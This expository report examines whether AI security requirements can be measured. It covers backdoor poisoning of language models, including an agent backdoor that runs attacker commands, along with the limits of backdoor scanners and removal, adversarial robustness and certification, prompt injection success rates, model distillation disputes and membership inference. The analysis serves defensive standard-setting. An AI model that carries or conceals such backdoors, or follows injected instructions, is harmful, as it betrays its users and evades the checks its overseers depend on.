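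Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes an agent run a command chosen by the attacker, then tested whether it survived the usual later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of the original training text and used a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request. After the later training, the success rate over 32 attempts was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. The backdoor did not show up in scores on ordinary tests. With a rarer trigger, the largest model's success rate was only 10.5%. In a single run with the rarer trigger and about 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate was 1.4%, so the number of documents needed evidently depends a lot on what the attacker wants. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect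 of their share of the training text.

Other evidence suggests the opposite about model size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a competitor. After later training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This attack planted an opinion that needs no trigger, which is a different target, so the two results may both be right. Together they make it risky to extrapolate to commercial models, which are much larger than any of the models tested.

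### A maximum percentage of bad data

A limit on the percentage of training data that may be corrupted would become weaker as models grew and were trained on more data. If a regulator set the limit at 0.001%, it would allow about 70 poisoned documents in the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model in the 2025 study, based on the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document. That is fewer than the 100 with which the attack failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, trained on 260 billion tokens, the same limit would allow about 1,550 poisoned documents, six times as many as the attack needed.

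A limit on the number of corrupted documents would avoid this problem, but the right limit would differ between an attack that makes a model produce gibberish and one that hijacks an agent. The limit would also be hard to check. If k of n documents are corrupted, an inspector who reads m of them at random finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − k/n)ᵐ. Suppose the 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 250 of those documents were corrupted. The inspector would have to read about 3.1 million documents for a 95% chance of finding a corrupted one, and would have to recognise it on sight.

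A limit on the percentage of poisoned data still makes some sense against attacks on general performance, where the damage grows with that percentage. Even there, testing performance directly would be simpler.

### Trying every trigger

An assessor who cannot count the poison also cannot rely on finding the trigger by trying inputs until the model misbehaves. The National Academies call it "intractable to test against all possible triggers", and a rough calculation supports them. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, so a trigger that is a fixed string of five tokens could take over 3 × 10²² forms. Trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years. A trigger can also be a topic, a writing style or a date, and nobody can list every possibility.

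The calculation rules out exhaustive search, but people also test AES without trying every key. An assessor could instead try to keep poison out, look for its traces in the parameters, limit its effects or remove it afterwards.

### Records of data origin

A developer can keep a record of where each training document came from, who labelled it and what has happened to it since. This is quite practical for the application sorter. The company knows which contractor labelled which applications, can have a second person relabel a sample, and can trace every record handled by a contractor who turns out to be dishonest.

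Text from the open web is much harder to trace. A record may correctly show that a document came from a certain website without showing who wrote it or why. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would reach a training set. About 3.4% of sampled web pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13% of all pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one modern training set.

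This estimate is useful to an assessor because it doesn't depend on a trigger. A standard could require a developer to insert harmless marked text into a copy of the raw data, run the usual filters and report how much gets through. But the result would be a poor guide to poison that looks different from the marked text. When Graf and colleagues used software to rewrite the text, as some developers do, the rewriting removed the signal from gibberish-style poison but kept about two thirds of the planted false claims. Hu and colleagues add that filters would have to catch nearly all the poison if a small, constant number of documents is enough to poison a model.

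### Scanning a finished model

Scanners look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and often repeat them when prompted in a certain way. The scanner collects this output, picks out recurring fragments and checks how the model reacts to each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's internal attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the output more predictable. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it can also set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time.

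Microsoft reports that the scanner works on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and rarely raises false alarms. It needs access to the model's files, so a customer who only has query access can't use it. It works best on backdoors whose trigger always produces the same output, and it may miss others. Hughes and colleagues note that it also assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt.

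Hughes and colleagues' own benchmark gives the assessor the model's parameters and a description of the feared behaviour, but no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. The simplest method was to try about 24,000 random tokens, plus the trigger, and rank them by how often they produced the behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. But the researchers had put it on the list themselves, so this shows only that an assessor might recognise the trigger after coming across it. Three methods that had to generate their own candidates never found it. False positives were also a problem. In one model, the typical random token got past the refusal to answer harmful requests 53% of the time, so a token that produces the feared behaviour is not necessarily a planted trigger.

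Other methods have only partly succeeded. The one in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases resembling the triggers of two of other researchers' backdoors, but none of the phrases activated the backdoors. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoor did, looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as a particular year. They found them for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

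Scanning can still be part of a measurable requirement if the requirement applies to the scanner. A laboratory could plant backdoors in some copies of a model, leave others clean, and require the scanner to meet a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate. The National Academies suggest something similar for systems that monitor a model in use. A good score would be evidence about the types of backdoor the laboratory planted, and an attacker who knew those types would choose another.

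### Provable limits

A developer can sometimes prove mathematically that a few corrupted records have not changed a decision, whatever the trigger. In one simple method, the developer of the application sorter splits the training records into 100 separate groups, trains one model on each group and decides by majority vote. Each record is in only one group, so r corrupted records can change at most r votes. Each changed vote narrows the gap between the two options by at most two, so a decision is safe from r corrupted records if the gap is larger than 2r. If 80 models vote to reject a candidate and 20 to invite, the gap is 60, and corrupting 29 records could not have reversed the outcome.

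This fits the definition of a measurable requirement well. A contract could demand, for example, that at least 95% of decisions on a test set be safe from 20 corrupted records. In use, the sorter could count the votes on each application and send those with a close vote to a recruiter, without anyone needing to know the trigger.

However, each model learns from only a hundredth of the data and will usually be less accurate. To guarantee an answer against 250 corrupted documents, the developer of a language model would need a gap of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 separately trained models. The method also does not protect against model poisoning if all the models start from the same tampered component. It suits small classifiers with well-kept records, where a dishonest contractor is the main concern.

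### Removal after discovery

Article 15(5) asks for measures to respond to and resolve attacks as well as prevent them. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, list the repair of poisoned models among the uses of machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen records from a trained model. The ideal result is a model that looks as if the developer had trained it without those records. Because training involves chance, the formal definition compares probabilities. For every set of possible outcomes B,

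P(unlearned model in B) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in B) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

The definition includes a quantity that could be given a passing value, but measuring it is too expensive for large models. Marino and colleagues explain that researchers use substitutes, such as accuracy or the success rate of a known attack. The developer also has to identify the bad records before removing them, and some studies suggest that removing only some of them can backfire.

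Attempts to remove a backdoor without knowing the poisoned records have had mixed results. Hughes and colleagues deleted parts of their models in the hope that backdoors were more localised than general skills. Removing half of the attention heads, one kind of component, cut the success rate of backdoors meant to bypass refusals from about 21% to 10%, but also lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. For backdoors that made the model's tone negative, removing 90% of the model raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while general knowledge fell to chance level. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, earlier research found that standard safety training also failed to remove backdoors, and that training on adversarial inputs made them harder to detect.

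The surest remedy is to discard the suspect records and train again from a clean starting point. Retraining the application sorter might take an afternoon, but retraining a large language model could cost millions. Once investigators know the trigger phrase, they can measure the attack success rate for it and its variations before and after the repair. This test would not detect a second backdoor with a different trigger.

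## Inputs made to cause errors, and what can be measured about them

An attacker who can only choose the input does not change the parameters θ. The developer has nothing to repair afterwards, but the attacker can attack again with another adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a report from a European standards body, calls the alteration a perturbation and defines it as a "semantically meaningless modification of an input". If an alteration doesn't change the meaning, the correct answer stays the same, so a tester can generate a million altered inputs and already know the correct answer to each. The standard measure for images relies on this.

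### Robust accuracy

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. CIFAR-10, a popular test set, contains small colour pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and ships. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a computer stores it as 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. An attacker changes the picture by changing some of these numbers.

Researchers usually measure the size of a change in one of two ways. The maximum measure, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value. Under a limit of 8/255, an attacker can move every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps, which people rarely notice. The Euclidean measure, written ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Under a limit of 0.5, an attacker can move one value by 127 steps but cannot move all 3,072 values by 8 steps, because that change has a size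 of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. Each limit allows some changes that the other forbids, so a score under one is a poor guide to the score under the other.

Whichever measure researchers choose, they write the limit as ε (epsilon). Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change of size at most ε:

(1/n) · Σ 1[ f_θ(xᵢ + d) = yᵢ for every d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε ]

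Here f_θ gives a class, ‖d‖ is the size of the change d, and 1[…] is one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The words "for every d" make this a worst-case measure, which security requires.

Robust accuracy can't be measured exactly by trying every altered version of each picture. If each of a picture's 3,072 values can change by a whole number up to 8 in either direction, each value has 17 options, and the picture has about 17³⁰⁷² altered versions, a number with almost 3,800 digits. Testers instead run an attack that searches for a change that causes an error, and they count the pictures on which the attack fails. Since a better search might have succeeded on some of those pictures, the result can overstate robust accuracy but can't understate it.

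### What RobustBench fixes in advance

The scores would mean very little if every laboratory chose its own attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Francesco Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues started in 2020, therefore fixes the test set, the attack, the size measure and ε. The attack, AutoAttack, combines four search methods, some of which use the model's internals and others only its outputs. RobustBench normally excludes models that behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for every input, because they can hinder the search without being more robust.

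With this settled, robust accuracy is a defined quantity with a method for measuring it, so a measurable requirement needs only a passing value. The organisers accept that attacks tailored to one defence "cannot be standardized by definition", but they welcome such tests from outsiders and show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found next to the AutoAttack result.

| Test set and limit | Leader's accuracy on unaltered images | Leader's robust accuracy |
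|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% (AutoAttack only) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% (AutoAttack only) |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of pictures in a hundred classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand. The figures for the two ℓ∞ tests on CIFAR come from RobustBench and its CIFAR-100 page. The other two come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares the leaderboard's models with undefended ones.

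An ordinary model with no defence classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but 0% under attack. A well-known defence from 2018 reached 44.04% under attack, so 73.71% is a real achievement. But progress on the leaderboard has stalled, since Bunzel found no model on it newer than 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same CIFAR-10 model in first place.

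The runner-up on CIFAR-10 scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a tailored attack cut its score to 73.10%. Bunzel uses only AutoAttack results and so names this model as the most robust, which means two careful comparisons of the same models disagree about which is the most robust. The AutoAttack-only figures in the table may also be too high, because they belong to models that use the same technique as this runner-up.

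### What would count as a pass?

A regulator could choose a passing value by looking at what the best models achieve. Anything above 73.71% would rule out every model on the CIFAR-10 list, and 100% may be unattainable. The paper behind the leading model, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90% as model size and the amount and quality of training data increase.

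In a small experiment, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human performance also levels off near 90%. This is because some changes within the limit spoil the picture, so that it no longer matches its original label. The permitted changes therefore aren't always "semantically meaningless", and a tester who takes the shortcut of keeping the original label will sometimes mark a sensible answer as an error.

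Making a model more robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. In a system that reads medical scans, this loss could harm more patients than attackers would. A rule on robust accuracy therefore needs a companion rule on ordinary accuracy, because otherwise a provider could comply with a model that is too inaccurate to use.

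The score also depends on how long the attack searches for errors. To save computing time, the experiments in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the CIFAR test pictures and cut the attack's search from 100 steps to 40. The shorter search let some borderline pictures survive the attack. This is harmless in a research paper if it is disclosed, but under internal control the provider runs its own test, and a shorter search gives it a better score. A standard would therefore have to fix the number of steps as well as ε.

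### Provable robustness

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to an input up to a certain size alters the model's answer. Within its stated limits, it rules out all successful attacks, whereas a failed attack leaves open the possibility that a stronger one would succeed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) worked out the method that most later research builds on.

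Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one. The new classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds normally distributed noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common class. The developer chooses σ, the standard deviation of the noise. The probability that f assigns the most common class to a noisy copy is p.

Now suppose an attacker changes the picture by d. The cloud of noisy copies moves by the same distance, but it still overlaps heavily with the old cloud, so the votes can't change much. Cohen and colleagues proved that the share of the leading answer falls at worst to

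Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and ‖d‖ is the Euclidean size. If all the other classes count as one rival, the leading answer wins as long as its share exceeds one half. That holds for every change smaller than the certified radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16, since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. An attacker therefore cannot change the answer by altering any thousand colour values by up to 9 steps each. The proof does not depend on how f works, so it applies even to a neural network too complicated to analyse.

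In practice nobody knows p exactly, so the software has to estimate it from a sample. If all 100 noisy copies in a sample get the same answer, a tester can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. To show with the same confidence that p is at least 0.99, the tester needs 688 copies that all get the same answer. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time.

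"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" reports certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. The best results on ImageNet were 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The model that reached 49% classified only 67% of unaltered photographs correctly, because the noise added for smoothing hides detail.

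### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only changes smaller than its radius, and in a large picture even a change too slight to see can exceed that. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, brightening every colour value by one step out of 255 is a change of size 1.52, which is outside a radius of 1.16. The model would probably still classify the photograph correctly, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. A small rotation can easily exceed the radius too.

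The proof guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If an attacker has already altered a picture by more than the radius, the system's wrong answer can also be certified. Certified accuracy on a test set avoids this problem because the tester knows the correct labels, but those labels aren't available when the system is in use.

The smoothed model may also abstain when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet model abstained on 12% of photographs when it used 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000. They point out that an attacker could force a high rate of abstention with changes slightly smaller than the radius. A certificate that protects the model's integrity may therefore not protect its availability.

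### Certification in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made certified radii larger and reduced the computation needed to certify them. A low noise level σ gives good results at small radii and a high one at large radii, so no single level works well for both. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second model to choose the noise for each picture. This choice must also be certified, since an attacker might otherwise manipulate it, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, the method's certified accuracy is 17.1% higher in relative terms than that of earlier methods that vary the noise. It needs about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

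Many of the best results come from systems that first clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than these systems and outperforms all others except them on ImageNet. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that replaces much of the sampling with calculation and is nearly ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing.

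Other researchers want certificates that don't depend on chance, so they build networks whose score can change by at most K for each unit of change in the input. For example, if K = 1 and a two-class model answers "yes" to positive scores, no change smaller than 0.8 can flip the answer for an input that scores 0.8. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach up to two billion parameters. At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, its certified accuracy reached 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of this type, but this is still well below the 37% that smoothing achieved in 2019.

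On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt model has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42. The table's leader scored 87.28% under attack at the slightly larger limit of 0.5. Because these are different models, the figures aren't lower and upper bounds on the robustness of either, but they give an idea of the remaining gap between proven accuracy and accuracy under attack. A standard that accepted only certificates would be unusually rigorous and would exclude many models that nobody has managed to break at that limit.

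Certification can extend to systems that contain a language model if the input is numerical. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise to numerical features of network traffic. The detector withstood fixed attacks more often than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because the attack figures leave out inputs that the detector had already got wrong. For the application sorter, a developer could certify that small changes to "years of experience" don't flip a decision, but this wouldn't cover the rest of the CV, which is text.

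### Why prompt injection has no epsilon

A tester might want to define robust accuracy for a recruiter's AI assistant that reads candidates' references, any of which may contain injected instructions. The tester could take a genuine reference, let an attacker change up to k words, and require the assistant's answer to stay the same.

No value of k works. Even if k is 1, the attacker can insert "not" before "reliable", which ought to change a competent assistant's answer. If k is 200, the attacker can replace the whole reference, which ought to change the answer too. Even a large k can miss an attack, because the attacker can write a harmful reference from scratch, and it need not resemble any harmless one.

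Counting changed characters makes more sense for a narrow classifier, such as a spam filter that has to cope with deliberate misspellings, than for an assistant or agent. An assistant or agent also has no list of classes to choose from, so the tester can't simply check whether it chose the right one. The tester doesn't know all the expected results in advance, which ETSI calls the test oracle problem. For example, two summaries of the same reference may differ in every sentence and both be fine. The tester can still specify a forbidden outcome for each scenario, such as the assistant emailing other candidates' files to an outsider, and check whether it happens.

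### Attack success rates

Developers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of a fixed set of attempts that end in the forbidden outcome. They often publish it in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, Anthropic's card of February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks the rate down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards:

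| Setting | Attempts | Success rate without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | Not needed |
| Operating a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The same model's results differ so much between coding and the bottom row that a buyer who saw only one of them could be misled, and a single success rate for the model would be meaningless. As with backdoors, a requirement has to name the number of attempts, and here it also has to name the setting and the safeguards. Even when the measured rate is 0%, the true rate could be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level if the 200 attempts were a random sample of attacks. Attackers don't pick their attacks at random, so even that limit may not hold.

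The success rate also depends on whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites a rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 in coding, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, in a test with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is a share of all attempts, the successes could all fall in fewer than one scenario in 200, or they could be spread one to a scenario, in which case the attacker would have succeeded at least once in 82% of the scenarios. If a requirement set a limit of 1% without defining the rate, a provider could choose whichever definition put it under the limit.

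In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the lowest success rate so far on a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan, an outside security company. That result is easier to trust than one from a developer's private test, but such benchmarks soon change. For Claude Sonnet 5, released the same month, Anthropic relied partly on a new benchmark. Rates from different benchmarks aren't comparable, so a requirement that sets a passing rate on one benchmark would have to be revised when the benchmark changes.

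A requirement for prompt injection can still be measurable. A contract could specify that, with safeguards on, no more than 5 of 100 listed scenarios may end in the forbidden outcome within 200 attempts each. This has a quantity, a method and a passing value, but no boundary like ε. A limit of 8/255 describes every permitted change, including changes that nobody has tried, so a certificate can cover them all and a new attack can expose a false claim. For prompt injection, the list of attempts is the only boundary, so the requirement does not cover an attacker who words an instruction differently.

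### Was the small-change model ever realistic?

There is a good case that small changes have always been a poor model of what real attackers do, which would make the lack of an ε a smaller loss. A candidate who wants to beat the application sorter has no reason to change only a few characters, and can rewrite the whole CV or add text that the software reads and a recruiter never sees. The standard test also gives attackers the model's parameters and exact control over every pixel, which many real attackers would struggle to get.

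The choice of measure can also mislead. In *Auto-ART* (2026), tests of ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard using several size measures and limits exposed failures that tests with a single measure had missed. The experiment with human viewers also showed that even a limit of 8/255 doesn't neatly separate harmless changes from harmful ones.

RobustBench defends research on small changes partly by its other uses, such as making models easier to interpret and more robust to new kinds of change. These are good reasons to do the research but weak reasons to put ε in a security standard. A better defence is that an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones. Allowing more changes cannot raise robust accuracy, so a model that scores 0% at 8/255 will also score 0% against any attacker with the same access and a wider choice of changes. A low score is therefore strong evidence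 of weakness if attackers can get that access, but a high score is much weaker evidence of strength because an attacker may make changes outside the limit.

For some systems, though, the small-change model describes the attacker fairly well. Someone who alters a medical scan to fool a diagnostic model needs the radiologist not to notice, and someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter needs it to look the same to its audience. In both cases the change must be small enough to escape human notice, so robust accuracy measures something close to the real risk. Nobody looks at a CV before the application sorter does, so its tester would learn more from a varied set of attempted manipulations, even if no ε limits the size of the changes.

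## Copied models and leaked data, and what can be measured about them

Every answer a model gives carries some information about its parameters θ and, through them, about its training data. Someone who can only ask questions and record the answers can therefore do damage without changing anything. The AI Act groups this damage under confidentiality attacks, but copied models and leaked data have different victims.

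Model extraction harms the model's owner, who paid to develop what someone else has copied. Membership inference can harm the people in the training data, for example when they are all patients with one disease. Reconstruction of training data harms them more directly, because the attacker recovers the contents of their records. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the recovery of individual records from model inversion, which recovers only what is typical of a class. But each class in a face-recognition model is one person, so model inversion can still reveal an individual's face. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces recognisable faces that researchers obtained this way.

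A provider has a good commercial reason to stop competitors from copying its model. A leak about a rejected applicant costs the provider much less, unless the law makes it expensive, so objective tests probably matter more for data leaks than for model copying.

### Copies that perform well and copies that give the same answers

Let f be the original model and g the copy. Researchers judge the copy by its accuracy, the share of test inputs it gets right, and by its fidelity, the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong:

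accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1[ g(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

fidelity = (1/n) · Σ 1[ g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) ]

If the application sorter and its copy each make the right yes-or-no decision on 95% of applications, their fidelity can be anywhere from 90% to 100%, depending on whether they get the same applications wrong. If each is right on only 70%, fidelity can be as low as 40%. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that a copy with high fidelity to an inaccurate model reproduces that model's mistakes.

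A competitor who wants to sell a copied CV sorter needs accuracy and has no use for the original's errors. A candidate who wants to test doctored CVs in private needs fidelity, because only a copy with the same weaknesses shows which CV will fool the original. Using a copy to develop attacks has worked with images. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes 2017 research in which a substitute model, trained on a classifier's answers, helped produce adversarial examples that also worked on other models.

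Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks, warns that ordinary inputs may never reach some branches of a decision tree, so a copy can score well without containing those branches. It recommends additional tests on inputs drawn evenly from the whole range of possible values.

Two language models seldom give identical answers, so researchers measure a copy's fidelity by scoring how similar its answers are to the original's. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six extraction methods with 1,000 queries each. The most faithful copy was not the most capable, and one of the most capable copies was the least faithful. Under a standard that limited only fidelity, that copy would count as the least worrying of the six, although a competitor might well prefer it.

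### Why researchers count queries

A model's answers reveal some of its behaviour, so almost any model that answers questions can be copied to some degree. Testers can therefore usefully measure how many queries it takes to make a copy of a given quality.

The number of queries needed to copy a model depends heavily on what the system returns. A simple points system with 20 weights and a starting value has 21 unknown numbers. If it reports exact scores, 21 suitable queries are enough to determine them all. If it answers only yes or no, each answer provides at most one bit of information, so determining 21 numbers to ten bits each takes at least 210 queries. Neural networks also generally take fewer queries to copy when they return confidence scores than when they return only decisions, although the minimum is harder to calculate. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* traces the research back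 to 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues copied linear models, decision trees and small neural networks with a moderate number of queries. By 2024, researchers had recovered some of the parameters of commercial language models.

A contract for the application sorter could require that no attack from an agreed list reach 90% fidelity on 10,000 new applications with fewer than 50,000 queries. This requirement is measurable, but the parties would have to agree on what counts as a query. If the sorter explains its decisions, one request for an explanation may make the software run the model hundreds of times, so *SoK* recommends that researchers state whether they count requests or runs. It also recommends reporting fidelity over a range of query budgets, since a single budget can hide how quickly a copy improves.

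As with robust accuracy, the test can overstate the model's security. A better attack might need only 5,000 queries, so the measured number is an upper limit on how many an attacker needs. Limiting the queries per customer doesn't stop customers who cooperate, since ten people with 5,000 queries each can pool their answers.

### The 2026 dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Competitors can also use it on each other's models, which led to a dispute between the United States and China in 2026.

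Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average is about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. Anthropic gives an example of the kind of prompt involved, a request for data analysis with complete reasoning, and concedes that it "may seem benign on its own". The company recognised the campaigns by their volume, their repetitiveness and signs of coordination between accounts, such as shared payment methods.

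A tester who examined those 16 million queries one at a time might therefore find nothing wrong with any of them. From an ordinary customer, the same request would be welcome business. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the company defines adversarial distillation as the "systematic and unauthorized" use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another model. Neither the system nor the lack of authorisation is visible in a single query. (Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the accounts broke its rules from the start, but that is a fact about the customer and not about the question.)

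In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused companies and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. In November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

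China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry describes distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accuses Washington of double standards because some American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models. A foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) credits China's progress to its own technological strength. In July, Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reported that some outside researchers saw no evidence for the claims about that model, and that some of them pointed to its technical innovations. The September advisory then claimed specifically that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant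 amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

The US and Chinese governments both accept distillation as a legitimate technique, but they disagree about how much of it has taken place, whether it was permitted and what effect it has had. Distillation isn't illegal, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) notes, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competing ones. A US official told Reuters, whose report AsiaOne carried, that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

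Outsiders can't easily settle this, because much of the evidence on scale comes from the logs of providers that compete with the companies they accuse. Some indirect evidence on effect comes from an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), who attributes the delay of Z.AI's next flagship model partly to better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, distillation mattered to Z.AI, and defences based on analysing many accounts together can make it harder.

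A standard could test such defences by mixing a simulated campaign into genuine traffic. The tester would measure the share of the campaign's accounts that the provider detects and the share of ordinary accounts it wrongly flags. False alarms deserve as much attention as detections. If 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to a campaign, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 900 campaign accounts and 9,990 ordinary ones. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. If the provider did this using that detector, more than nine in ten of the accounts receiving altered answers would belong to innocent customers.

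Small campaigns would be even harder to detect. AsiaOne reports that in 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's large models. Fifty accounts could collect that many answers with 100 questions each. The agencies also urge American companies to share what they observe, because a campaign spread over several providers may look unremarkable to each. A conformity assessment that examines one provider at a time can't measure how well this sharing works.

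### Why average accuracy misleads about membership

The share of false alarms is just as important in membership inference. Carlini and colleagues define the attack as a game. A challenger trains a model, tosses a coin, and shows the attacker either a record from the training data or a new one from the same source. The attacker, who can query the model, guesses which it is. For years researchers mostly reported balanced accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half the records are members:

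balanced accuracy = ½ · (true positive rate + true negative rate)

The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the true negative rate is the share of non-members that the attacker calls non-members. Guessing at random gives 50%.

An attack that correctly identifies 1% of the members and labels everyone else a non-member has a balanced accuracy of (1% + 100%) / 2, or 50.5%, which looks almost like guessing. But if the training data held the records of 100,000 patients, the attacker would know for certain that 1,000 particular people were among them.

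Balanced accuracy can also overstate a leak. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and held out another 25,000 as non-members. They then tried a simple attack that relies on models making smaller errors on their training examples. Its balanced accuracy was 60%, which seems to indicate a serious leak, but it was right only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures it rated most likely to be members. The attack was good at recognising non-members, which rarely harms anyone.

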